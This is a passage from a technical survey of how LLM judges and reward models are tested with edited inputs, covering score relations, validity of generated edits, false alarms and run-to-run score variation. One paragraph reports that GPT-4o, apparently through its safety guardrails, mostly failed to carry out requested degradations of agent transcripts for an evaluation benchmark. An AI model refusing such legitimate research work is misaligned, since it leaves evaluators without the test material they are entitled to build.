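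A tester who reads the rubric first can avoid some of these mistakes. In a demonstration by Hassell and colleagues, the language model that planned the tests left out changes in wordiness, because the rubric explicitly rewarded depth.

Hedging is harder, because the right amount depends on how certain the facts are. "You could perhaps try leaving it for something like an hour" is a worse instruction than "Leave it for an hour." But if someone asks whether vinegar will damage a kettle of unknown make, a plain "no" is overconfident, and a hedge improves the answer.

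People don't reliably reward the right amount of assertiveness either. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Ratings rose with assertiveness across the three versions, with cautious answers rated lowest and authoritative ones slightly above the unmodified ones. When the researchers checked a subset of answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the unmodified ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowd raters believed the cautious answers contained more errors.

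### Originals that are already flawed

Suppose the kettle answer had said to rinse the kettle "zero times", and an edit meant to corrupt numbers changed this to "twice". The edit would repair the answer, and a good judge would raise its score. If the edit changed "zero times" to "never", the answer would be just as bad.

Doddapaneni and colleagues argue that this risk hardly matters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote FBI's original answers, and the team checked a random 25% of them and found them mostly correct. They add that the quality of the originals "is not critical" because they only check whether the score drops.

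The argument holds when the original's flaws are in parts of the answer that the edit doesn't touch. If an edit adds a false date to an answer with a clumsy opening, the edited version is still worse, so a mediocre original can work. The argument fails when the edit touches the part that was already wrong. If a maths solution already has a wrong final answer, a new slip in the second line may not deserve a further penalty under a rubric that only credits correct results. The team's students compared every edited answer with its original and kept it as a damaging edit only if it deserved a penalty. This catches edits that change nothing, but an error in the original is easy to miss when the original is the standard of comparison.

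This matters more when the conclusion has to be precise. If 5% of the originals are already wrong in the part being edited, and the edit makes them no worse, a perfect evaluator would lower its score in only 95% of cases. The evaluators in FBI missed more than half of the quality drops on average, so a five-point correction would still leave them with a high miss rate. But if two judges miss 4% and 7%, the same flaw could account for most of their misses.

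The claim is weakest for the part of FBI that gives the evaluator the original answer as a reference. A perfect score for the edited answer counts as a failure there, even if the edit accidentally fixed an error and the score is correct. Hassell and colleagues damage only answers that score above the bottom of the scale, but this doesn't solve the problem, because an answer that scores 6 out of 10 can still be wrong in the part that the edit changes.

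### Flaws too small for the scale

Changing "an hour" to "55 minutes" in the kettle instructions makes no practical difference. Misspelling "vinegar" is a real flaw, but on a scale from 1 to 3 it may not justify lowering the answer from "good" to "mediocre". A judge that leaves the score unchanged may have noticed the misspelling and weighed it correctly.

A judge's explanation can show whether it noticed an error that it didn't penalize. Doddapaneni and colleagues examined the explanations given for damaged answers whose scores hadn't changed, and in some cases the evaluator had mentioned the error. They count these cases as failures because their annotators had accepted every damaging edit as deserving a penalty. But an error can deserve a penalty smaller than a whole point on a three-point scale. Performance improved slightly when they widened the scale to five points, but most of the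 misses remained, so scale width alone doesn't explain them.

### Flaws that the task permits

In 71 FBI cases, the edit disturbs the chronological or logical order of a long answer. This plainly damages the kettle instructions, because nobody should rinse before boiling. But the benchmark's long-form prompts also include storytelling, and a story may open with a funeral and then go back forty years. Unless the prompt asks for events in order, the rearranged story may be as good as the original or better.

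Fiction and role-play permit many other supposed flaws. A character can speak ungrammatically, a narrator can get the year wrong, and a satirical news report can make false statements. The prompt can also turn something harmless into a flaw. A fourth tip is an error if the user asked for three, but not if they asked for "some tips". For this reason, FBI defines its edits that do too much or too little by what the question explicitly requests.

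If the students who vetted FBI noticed that an edit was only a harmless change of order, they could move it to the group of edits that should leave the score unchanged. A script that applies the same edit to thousands of prompts has no such safeguard. Wu and Aji avoided the problem by dropping writing and role-play questions from their question set because they considered people's assessments of creative writing too subjective.

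### Competent readers who disagree

If a tester adds a joke about hard water to the kettle answer, some readers will find it more helpful and others less, and neither group is wrong. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two sources of such disagreement. A task is ambiguous when the instruction omits context that a reader needs, such as whether the user wants a quick fix or an explanation. It is vague when the concept itself is poorly defined, as "helpful" often is.

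Asking more people doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the form of the question affects the result. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where a rater has to select one option, with response sets, where a rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

Suppose 100 people compare the kettle answer with and without the joke. On careful reading, 30 accept only "worse", 20 accept only "not worse", and 50 would accept either. If those 50 all pick "not worse" when forced to choose, the result is 30 to 70 against the tester's relation. If they all pick "worse", it is 80 to 20 in favor, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Response sets would show that 80 people accept "worse" and 70 accept "not worse", so a strict relation in either direction would be unjustified.

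Guerdan and colleagues write this as

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ gives the share of raters who, on careful reading, would accept each set of options. E describes how often lapses of attention change a rater's set, F describes how raters pick one option from their set, and O is the forced-choice result. The paper proves that, even without lapses, O determines θ only if the task offers a separate option for every set a rater might hold. In the example, a split of 30 to 70 could also come from 70 people who firmly reject "worse". Adding the option "either is reasonable" would distinguish the two cases.

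The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. These experiments concern agreement with people rather than score relations, but a tester who polls readers on whether an edit should raise or lower the score faces the same problem.

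### How people rate flawed answers

Whether people mark an answer down for an inserted factual error depends on who they are and how bad the error is, even though a lower score seems the easiest expected direction to defend for this kind of edit.

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 types of answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected by hand those that didn't follow the instructions. Some types contained minor factual errors, such as invented names or wrong numbers. Others contained major ones, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. They compared every pair of types on every question in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The judges included 377 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

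The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins, ties and losses into one number per player. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
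| About three minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical errors but no factual ones, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

The correct answer's expected score against an answer with one minor error is 0.52 for the crowd and 0.54 for the experts. Against an answer with three major errors, it is only 0.59 for the crowd but 0.83 for the experts. The crowd also rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones, while the experts did the opposite.

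The expected direction holds on average for both groups, but the effect almost disappears for a single minor error. The experts' 25-point gap is also too small to trust, since each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. GPT-4 wrote each type as a separate answer instead of editing the correct one, so other differences in content may have affected the ratings. In the published example about stress, the answers with and without errors recommend different activities.

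Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 ordinary model outputs from 1 to 5, and another group mark which of ten types of error each output contained. They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowers the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

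Their second experiment suggests why. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality ratings (0.68), though the correlation doesn't show which caused the other. A wrong figure may therefore lower the human rating of a cautious answer but not of a confident one.

Asking raters about accuracy alone doesn't fully solve this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included outputs from a different prompt. These should have scored badly for relevance but normally for factual accuracy, since raters were supposed to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters marked them down for accuracy too, seemingly because they had decided the answers were bad and then found more faults in them.

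### Following people or the criterion

If a relation requires an edit to lower the score but people wouldn't lower it, a judge that keeps the score the same violates the relation even though it matches human ratings. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of 12 biases in LLM judges, raises the underlying question of whether models should copy human habits of judgment or overcome them.

The case for basing the expected direction on human preferences is strongest for reward models, which are trained to predict which response a person prefers. If the people in the training data did not penalize minor errors, a reward model that does the same has learned its task. A violation under a strict test would then reflect a problem with the data, or with the decision to use preferences at all, and calling it a modelling error would be misleading.

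This defense is weaker when the raters missed the error. The experts in Wu and Aji's study had the same instructions as the crowd and penalized major errors far more. Hosking and colleagues found many errors that their crowd workers had overlooked. So at least part of the crowd's leniency came from not checking, and someone who follows false advice suffers the consequences whether or not a rater noticed the error. If the stated criterion is accuracy, an evaluator that doesn't penalize the error should fail the test, even if hurried readers missed it too.

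Tone, humor and ease of reading, by contrast, have no standard apart from readers' reactions. If attentive readers don't mind three extra sentences in the kettle answer, a tester has no grounds for saying the answer got worse.

Raters can agree that an answer contains one minor error, such as a wrong date, and still disagree about whether it should lower the score for a criterion like "overall quality". A tester can point out the error and ask them to rate the answer again. If the ratings fall, the raters had missed the error. If they stay the same, the raters don't think it matters much, and the tester can justify only the weaker relation that the score must not rise.

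### Repairing the relation

The most direct remedy is to have the judge score a single criterion. Whether changing the date should lower a helpfulness score is debatable, but it should lower a factual accuracy score almost by definition. Wu and Aji tried this by collecting separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4's judgments improved clearly, especially on accuracy, but the crowd workers' did not. However, if developers use a single overall score, this tests a different judge from the one they use. A judge that detects false dates when asked only about accuracy may still ignore them when giving an overall score.

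Changing the question can also make the expected direction clearer. Hassell and colleagues add a requirement to the user's request and leave the answer unchanged. If the kettle question also asks for a method without vinegar, the old answer is incomplete, regardless of anyone's preferences about length or tone. These edits test only whether the judge checks answers against instructions.

A ranking relation applies the same edit to both responses and expects their order to stay the same, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether the edit is harmful. For example, Wu and colleagues rename variables and strip the spacing in two pieces of code. Both become equally ugly, so the evaluator should still prefer the better one. This relation can't test whether the evaluator notices the flaw, because both responses have it.

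The edit must also harm both responses equally, and a random edit may not. One test prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one lists sharks, whales and dolphins. One of the edits deletes a random word from each response. If it removes "shark" from the first and "whales" from the second, the first names only one animal and the second names the requested two, so a good reward model should reverse its ranking.

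The expected direction is more certain when the errors are larger. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) wrote ten tasks with five requirements each. For each task, they built a series of answers, each meeting all the requirements met by the one before it and one more, so later answers are better on this checklist without any trade-off. When two answers were one requirement apart, three small open models from 2024 picked the better one in 61%, 100% and 94% of cases. When they were five apart, all three models picked the better one every time.

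A test with only the largest gap would have found no difference between the three judges. Testing only large errors reduces false alarms but makes subtle blind spots harder to detect. A graded series keeps some of that ability because it also includes small gaps. A judge may miss those small gaps because of its instructions, so the results need careful interpretation. When Usami and colleagues gave the third judge a stricter prompt, its success rate at the smallest gap fell from 94% to 50%, mostly because it declared more ties. The same prompt also stopped it from favoring one answer over another when both met the same requirements, so part of the drop may be due to greater caution.

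A graded series also needs evidence that its levels are in the right order. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare generated answers with expert-written ones at each level for 20 questions, without knowing which was which. The evaluators rated 85% of the pairs as ties. This supports using generated edits in place of expert ones, but since the evaluators knew the intended levels, it doesn't show that a reader who didn't know them would put the five answers in the same order.

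Testers can also state the relation as a tendency over many cases, in which the edit should lower the score clearly more often than it raises it. This suits edits that usually do harm, such as padding an answer that is already complete. Suppose padding makes 80 of 100 answers worse and leaves the other 20 as good as before. A judge that lowers the scores of 75 of those 80 and leaves the other scores unchanged has missed five. Under a strict relation for each case, it would show 25 violations, 20 of them false alarms. But to interpret the 75, the tester needs to know that 80 answers got worse, which only a careful study of the answers can establish. Developers also can't use a tendency to identify which individual scores are wrong, and a good average can hide a type of question on which the judge always fails.

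If none of this works, the tester can drop the relation. Usami and colleagues excluded pairs of different natural-language answers that were supposed to be equally good, because nobody had independently confirmed that they were. They used exact copies instead, and for code they used programs whose equivalence they could verify on a limited set of inputs. Dropping such relations removes tests of tone, storytelling and the right amount of detail, but leaves tests of dates, sums and explicit instructions. A judge could then pass every remaining test and still be poor at grading the open-ended answers that developers wanted it for.

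## Making the edited inputs and checking that they are valid tests

A test needs a defensible score relation and a pair of inputs that fits it, and a useful suite needs hundreds of these pairs. In most recent tools, one language model writes the edited inputs and another checks them, so a violation can result from an error by the judge or by either of these models.

### Choosing what to edit

Four pieces of text affect a judge's score: the prompt that tells it how to grade, the rubric, the user's input and the output under evaluation. Hassell and colleagues write the score as

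z = κ(M(P, R, x, y)).

P, R, x and y are those four texts in order, M is the judge model with its settings, and κ is the code that extracts a score from the model's reply. The paper's tool, MAWILE, edits the four texts and keeps M and κ fixed. It has 16 invariance edits and 7 directional ones. A fixed rule carries out four of these 23 edits, and a language model writes the other 19.

| Text edited | Score should stay the same | Score should fall |
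|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | Move the output-format instructions to the front (rule); ask for a different style of reasoning; change the judge's persona; paraphrase | none |
| Rubric | Reorder the criteria (rule); paraphrase them | none |
| User input | Add small typos; paraphrase; add irrelevant context; cut redundant context | Add a requirement that the output doesn't meet |
| Evaluated output | Change the format; change the tone; change the expressed confidence; change the length | Delete the last part (rule); break a required format; insert an unsupported claim; insert a factual or reasoning error; drop required content; refuse an answerable request |
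| Two texts together | Swap the order of two outputs (rule); rename entities in both the input and the output | none |

The catalogue has no directional edits to the prompt or the rubric. A stricter rubric should lower scores only for outputs that fail the new requirements, and the tester would have to identify those outputs.

An edit to the prompt or rubric applies to every item in the dataset. If a paraphrase of the rubric slightly tightens one criterion, it can invalidate hundreds of test cases, whereas a bad edit to an output invalidates only one. Even if the paraphrase is good, those hundreds of cases only test how the judge responds to that one paraphrase.

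Whether a change in expressed confidence belongs in the middle column depends on the criterion, as it does for changes in length and layout. MAWILE's catalogue treats such a change as harmless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tests judges on whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. Under that criterion, dropping "may" from "The method may improve performance in this basin" should change the verdict, because it makes the claim stronger.

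Editing the input has an advantage for directional tests because the judged text stays exactly the same, so its length or style can't explain a change in score. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges of answers based on retrieved documents, edits those documents. A language model picks one value that the correct answer depends on and rewrites every passage that states or implies it. If the news item about the museum said 9,000 visitors instead of 12,000, the unchanged summary would be wrong. The rewriting has to be thorough. If the item still mentioned 400 visitors a day, readers could work out the old monthly figure, and the summary would only be doubtful. The study runs five checks on each rewrite and leaves the 25 records that failed out of its main conclusions.

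### Edits by rule and edits by a language model

A rule makes exactly the change its author specified, so when code swaps two answers or reorders the blocks of a rubric, nobody has to check that the content survived. But a rule can make the specified change to the text without changing the meaning as the tester intended. For example, MAWILE's rule for incomplete answers deletes the last separable part of a response. It would delete the instruction to rinse from the kettle answer, leaving the answer incomplete. If the answer had ended with "Hope that helps!", the rule would remove nothing of value, and an unchanged score would be correct. Hassell and colleagues therefore check the meaning of some rule-based edits too.

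Simple rules can't paraphrase an essay or invent a plausible false claim. For 15 of their 36 relations, Cho and colleagues used ordinary code, for example to insert keyboard errors or append a random sentence. For the other 21, they gave a few examples to Hermes 2, an open language model, and had it write the edits. An edit can change an input too much to be a valid test. One of their misspelling edits turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and failing to answer the second question doesn't show that a model is faulty.

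The model that writes the edits also affects the results. Hassell and colleagues swapped one writer model for another while keeping the judges and the list of edits fixed. The share of damaged outputs that judges marked down changed by 7.5 percentage points on average, while the share of failed invariance tests changed by only 0.5 points. One model's "factual inconsistency" may be much more obvious than another's, so detection rates from suites with different writers aren't directly comparable.

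Safety training can also interfere with making the edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* used GPT-4o to edit transcripts of AI agents from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. Human reviewers changed 14 of the 16 transcripts that GPT-4o was meant to make worse, but only 2 of the 16 it was meant to improve. The paper attributes this mainly to GPT-4o's safety guardrails.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, gives its writer model the definition of one type of failure and one place to put it, such as a single step in the agent's log. The model must leave everything else unchanged. The edited text must also stay fluent, because otherwise a judge that lowered its score for clumsy prose would seem to have detected the failure.

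### Three conditions for a valid test

Ludwick and Hsiao separate three ways in which a test can go wrong. Each of their tests starts from a recipe, which describes an edit and the score relation that should follow from it. A language model then writes the actual cases. A case is valid if three conditions hold:

- A (alignment): the recipe and its relation fit the criterion.
- Z (realization): the edited text carries out the edit.
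- I (applicability): the relation holds for this particular pair of texts.

Suppose the recipe is to add a claim to the summary that the news item doesn't support, which should lower the faithfulness score. If the judge scores fluency instead, A fails. If the writer model adds "The museum opened on 4 May", Z fails, because the news item supports that claim. If the summary already deserved the lowest score, I fails, because no edit can lower the score further.

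Write J for the event that all three conditions hold. By the chain rule of probability,

Pr(J) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z),

where the bar means "given". Ludwick and Hsiao estimated each factor for their own system, SANE, and for Judge Reliability Harness, with Claude Opus 5 writing the tests for both.

| Factor | Ludwick and Hsiao (SANE) | *Judge Reliability Harness* |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(A) | 0.812 | 0.714 |
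| Pr(Z given A) | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Pr(I given A and Z) | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Product, Pr(J) | 0.57 | 0.61 |

At ten cases per recipe, SANE's 133 recipes allow 1,330 cases. Of these, 1,080 belong to recipes that fit their criterion, about 765 of those carry out the edit, and about 755 of those are valid. Of the 350 cases for Judge Reliability Harness, 250 belong to recipes that fit their criterion, 215 of those carry out the edit, and 212 of those are valid.

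The totals are close, but the losses occur at different stages. SANE's tailored recipes fit their criterion more often but are harder to carry out, probably because insulting a group without swearing takes more skill than changing a layout.

Failures cluster by recipe. About 70% of the cases from SANE's suitable recipes were valid. If every recipe had had the same 70% chance of producing a valid case, about 3 of the 108 recipes would have had all ten cases valid (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), but 22 did. A tester can therefore raise the share of valid cases by checking a few from each recipe and dropping the recipes that the writer model keeps getting wrong. Ludwick and Hsiao count a recipe as validated if at least six of its ten cases are valid, and 77 of the 133 recipes met this threshold.

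The third factor is surprisingly high. Originals that already contain the error, or stories in which the supposed flaw does no harm, would lower I, and the figures suggest that such cases make up little more than 1%. This may be because the source texts were all summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, where a false statement is nearly always a flaw. Or the model that checked the cases may have agreed too easily, because its prompt included the expected relation.

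### When a language model does the checking

Three GPT-5.2 votes determined Z and I, as they did recipe suitability, and no human annotated the tests. The 0.57 and 0.61 are therefore GPT-5.2's approval rates. Taking three votes from one model reduces random errors, but if the model misunderstands "professionalism", all three votes will tend to be wrong in the same way. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human annotation would give an independent estimate of the panel's error.

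*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports such errors for two LLM checkers that assessed 529 pairs of restaurant reviews, each an original and an edit meant to change the opinion of the food or the service. According to human labels, 89 of the edits had failed. Together, the checkers rejected 84% of the failed edits, but also half of the 440 good ones. That left about 14 bad edits and 220 good ones, raising the share of good edits from 83% to 94%. Some of the rejected edits had defects that the human labels didn't cover, such as poor fluency.

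A bad edit that passes the check can cause a false alarm. Rejecting a good edit wastes time and can also make the judge look better than it is. Suppose the checker and the judge both tend to miss changed numbers. The checker compares the museum summary with a copy in which 12,000 has become 2,000, finds no damage and rejects the case, so the test that would have exposed the judge's weakness never runs. Shared weaknesses can also make the judge look better in invariance tests. The checker approves a paraphrase that has lost a detail, and the judge passes because it misses the loss too.

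For this reason, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses models from three different families to write, check and judge its edits. Human annotators decide the expected direction, with a minimum agreement of 0.75. The paper argues that if a model decided whether an edit should change the verdict, the experiment would test a model against itself. *Judge Reliability Harness* also separated the roles on its benchmarks without agents, with GPT-4o mini as the writer and Gemini 3 Pro as the checker. But when Gemini raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked its own work instead.

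Testers can also test the checker. *Decodability Is Not Validity* planted edits that reversed opinions, changed occupations or garbled the text, and the two checkers accepted at most 10% of each kind. When the checkers were given edits they had already accepted, in a new order, they accepted only 86–94% of them again, so some of their rejections are due to chance.

Human checks are the usual standard, and in FBI people vetted every edit. In *Time to REFLECT*, two annotators with graduate-level expertise confirmed that, in every pair, the edited version contains the intended failure, the original doesn't, and the edit introduced no other major failure. Their agreement was 0.86 on kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. An original could pass these checks even if it had other errors.

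People can also disagree about which edits are valid. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), researchers in language processing accepted, in all but one category, a much smaller share of edits than one of the paper's authors did. They were stricter about both human-written and generated edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* reports that its edits for three benchmarks needed no human corrections, which is hard to interpret without knowing how strict the reviewers were.

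### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

A rewrite can make the intended edit and also change other things. A language model that makes an answer less friendly may also correct its spelling, and a change in score could then come from either. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction for reward models. It estimates how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, changes the reward on average, so it doesn't give a pass or fail for each case.

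RATE has a language model rewrite each original to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to restore it. It compares these two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing the original with the first rewrite. Since a language model wrote both, both should have clean spelling, whereas the original may contain typos.

Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of response y that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For an original that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

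δ = r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

For an original without it, the estimate is

δ = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The RATE estimate of the average effect is the mean of δ over all responses.

Reber and colleagues tried the method on a case with a known answer by measuring whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero, but they added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2 for the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further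 from zero, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, stayed close to it.

The reason is simple algebra. Let e₁ be the error in the reward from side effects when the model writes a version with the attribute, and e₀ the error when it writes one without. Then

δ = true effect + e₁ − e₀.

If the model corrects typos in both directions, e₁ and e₀ are equal and cancel. Suppose the kettle answer is friendly but has typos, and friendliness raises the reward by 1 point while the typos lower it by 2. The rewards below are invented.

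| Side effects of rewriting | Original (friendly, typos) | First rewrite (neutral) | Second rewrite (friendly) | Original minus first rewrite | Second minus first rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos corrected | 4 | 5 | 6 | −1 | +1 |
| Typos corrected, and a tip worth 0.5 added to friendly versions only | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | −1 | +1.5 |

In the first row, a single rewrite gives the wrong sign, but the double rewrite gives the right answer. In the second row, the side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite, so the double rewrite is still off by half a point.

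The method also works only if the attribute and the side effects contribute to the reward separately. If the reward model rewarded friendliness only in text without typos, the true effect for this original would be 0, but RATE's estimate would be 1 because neither rewrite has typos. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if side effects don't depend on the direction and simply add to the reward. The two rewrites in a pair can still differ by accident, so using individual pairs as test cases would produce some false alarms.

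The correction made a large difference for several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues compared RATE with the difference in average reward between responses with and without an attribute. This simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons, because long and short responses also differ in other ways. NCSOFT had built one of the models to address several supposed biases in an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's measure, it improved on the earlier model less than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

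It also seems doubtful that lengthening and shortening an answer have equal side effects, since a model has to add something to lengthen it and choose what to cut to shorten it. Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a sentiment classifier, on which length should have almost no effect. The estimated effect was close to zero, even when most of the long reviews in the data were positive. This is reassuring, but a reward model might respond to added material that a sentiment classifier would ignore.

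### How many violations are false alarms

The most direct evidence about bad tests comes from people reading the violations. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks, most of which expect the output to stay the same. They implemented 36 and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 across four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities. On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

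The manual check covered three violations drawn at random from each combination of model, task and relation, and 62% of them were real failures. Because of this sampling, the 62% is an average over relations that gives rare and common violations similar weight. The paper reports 967 violations in its results section but 937 in its introduction.

If 18% of tests end in a violation and 38% of violations are false alarms, about 7% of all tests gave a false alarm. Most of the tests were sound, but real failures were also uncommon, so a small share of bad tests accounted for a large share of the violations.

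Bad edits, like originals that are already flawed, matter more for strong judges. If 60 of 1,000 edits meant to do damage do none, the same 6% as among the accepted restaurant reviews, a judge that correctly leaves those 60 scores alone produces 60 false alarms. These make up 11% of its violations if it misses half of the 940 edits that did do damage, but 56% if it misses only 5% of them.

Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms in the study. They changed the text too much, as with "apitpul", or too little when the relation required a different output. Other false alarms came from errors in comparing outputs. For example, the software sometimes failed to match two differently worded answers that both meant "unknown". Tests of judges largely avoid this problem because scores are numbers.

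The false-alarm rate also varied widely. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the testing tool, reports rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. For example, replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the correct answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may properly raise its sentiment score. Earlier studies of language software reported rates between 0% and 57%. An overall rate is therefore of little use for a particular suite, and testers will learn more by reading a few violations for each relation and task.

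The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also compare checking the relation with checking the outputs against those answers. In about 11% of tests, the relation failed although the original output was correct, which usually indicates an error on the edited input or a false alarm. In about 27%, the relation held although the original output was wrong, as happens in an invariance test when the model makes the same mistake on both inputs.

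A team that can't read every violation can still use the violation rate to compare versions of a system. Terragni recommends rerunning the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for drift. This works best with a fixed set of edited inputs, because the invalid tests are then the same each time and are less likely to explain a sudden rise in the rate.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal a bad edit, however. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the violations people had checked, 46% of those caused by a bad edit recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real failures. The edited text is the same in every run, so if the edit changed the meaning, even a perfect model will keep producing the violation.

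## Separating violations from random variation in scores

Even when the edit is valid and the relation is correct, a single score difference may be random variation, because an LLM judge can score the same text differently on two calls. Suppose a judge gives the museum summary 8 and the copy with the wrong visitor count 7. The error may have lowered the score, or the original could also have received a 7 on another call.

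### How much scores vary on their own

A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Earlier studies summarized in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

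Judges' verdicts can change between repeated runs even at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on standard benchmarks at this setting. Flip rates ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark, to 9.7%. On the same benchmark as Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on the items where its verdict changed at least once. A likely cause is rounding that depends on which other requests the server is handling. The study didn't isolate the causes, however, and all four judges ran on one cloud platform.

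A benchmark total can stay stable while individual scores vary between runs. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge rescored the answers of three models five times at temperature 0.7. The models' total scores moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet between 10% and 14% of the 9,045 individual answers didn't get the same score in all five runs. This variation affects metamorphic tests because they compare individual answers.

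### The repeated baseline

The remedy is to score each unedited item several times before testing any edits. Hassell and colleagues use the most frequent verdict as the baseline for a judge that returns categories, and the mean for one that returns numbers. They also record how often the judge gives the same unedited item different results.

Suppose ten runs on the museum summary give 8, 8, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 8, 7 and 8. The mode is 8 and the mean is 7.9. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 23 have different scores and 2 differ by more than one point. An edit with no effect would therefore appear to change the score about 51% of the time with a tolerance ε of 0, and about 4% of the time with ε = 1.

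This gives a way to set ε. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of chance violations, such as 5%, and takes the smallest tolerance that keeps repeated runs below it. The estimate should come from many items, since one summary may be unusually easy to score. If the scores are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the difference between two runs has standard deviation σ√2, and the 5% tolerance is

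ε = 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.8σ.

For the standard deviations above, ε would be about 0.2, 1.6 and 2.8 points. A tolerance of 2.8 would hide many real faults. Averaging k runs of both the original and the edited text divides ε by √k, so four runs of each would reduce it to 1.4. Lowering the temperature also helps, but if developers use the higher temperature in practice, the result describes a different judge from the one they use.

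A single ε for all items is a compromise, because the variation is so uneven. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of closely matched responses 50 times each. With n_A, n_B and n_tie as the counts of the three verdicts in N runs, the flip rate of an item is

FR = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N.

The average was 13.6%, but the medians were 4% and 6%, and one item reached 56%. The majority verdict needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-run majority. The order of the two responses varied at random between runs, so these figures also include any effect of position. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for leaderboards.

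Studies also count flips in different ways. If a judge prefers A in 90% of runs and B in 10%, Yagubyan's formula gives a flip rate of 10%, but two randomly chosen runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The count should match the test, so a tester who compares one run on the original with one run on the edited text should use 18%.

The baseline also has to be recent. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score student essays at least three times each, and compared successive versions of several models. All five version changes shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. If a provider updates a model between the baseline and the test, the tester may mistake the shift for an effect of the edit. Scoring originals and edited copies in mixed order reduces this risk.

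More repeats reduce random variation in the baseline but don't make it more accurate. On most of Sunkavalli's essay sets, a judge's averaged scores were still less accurate than those of a second trained human rater.

### How often a judge passes by luck

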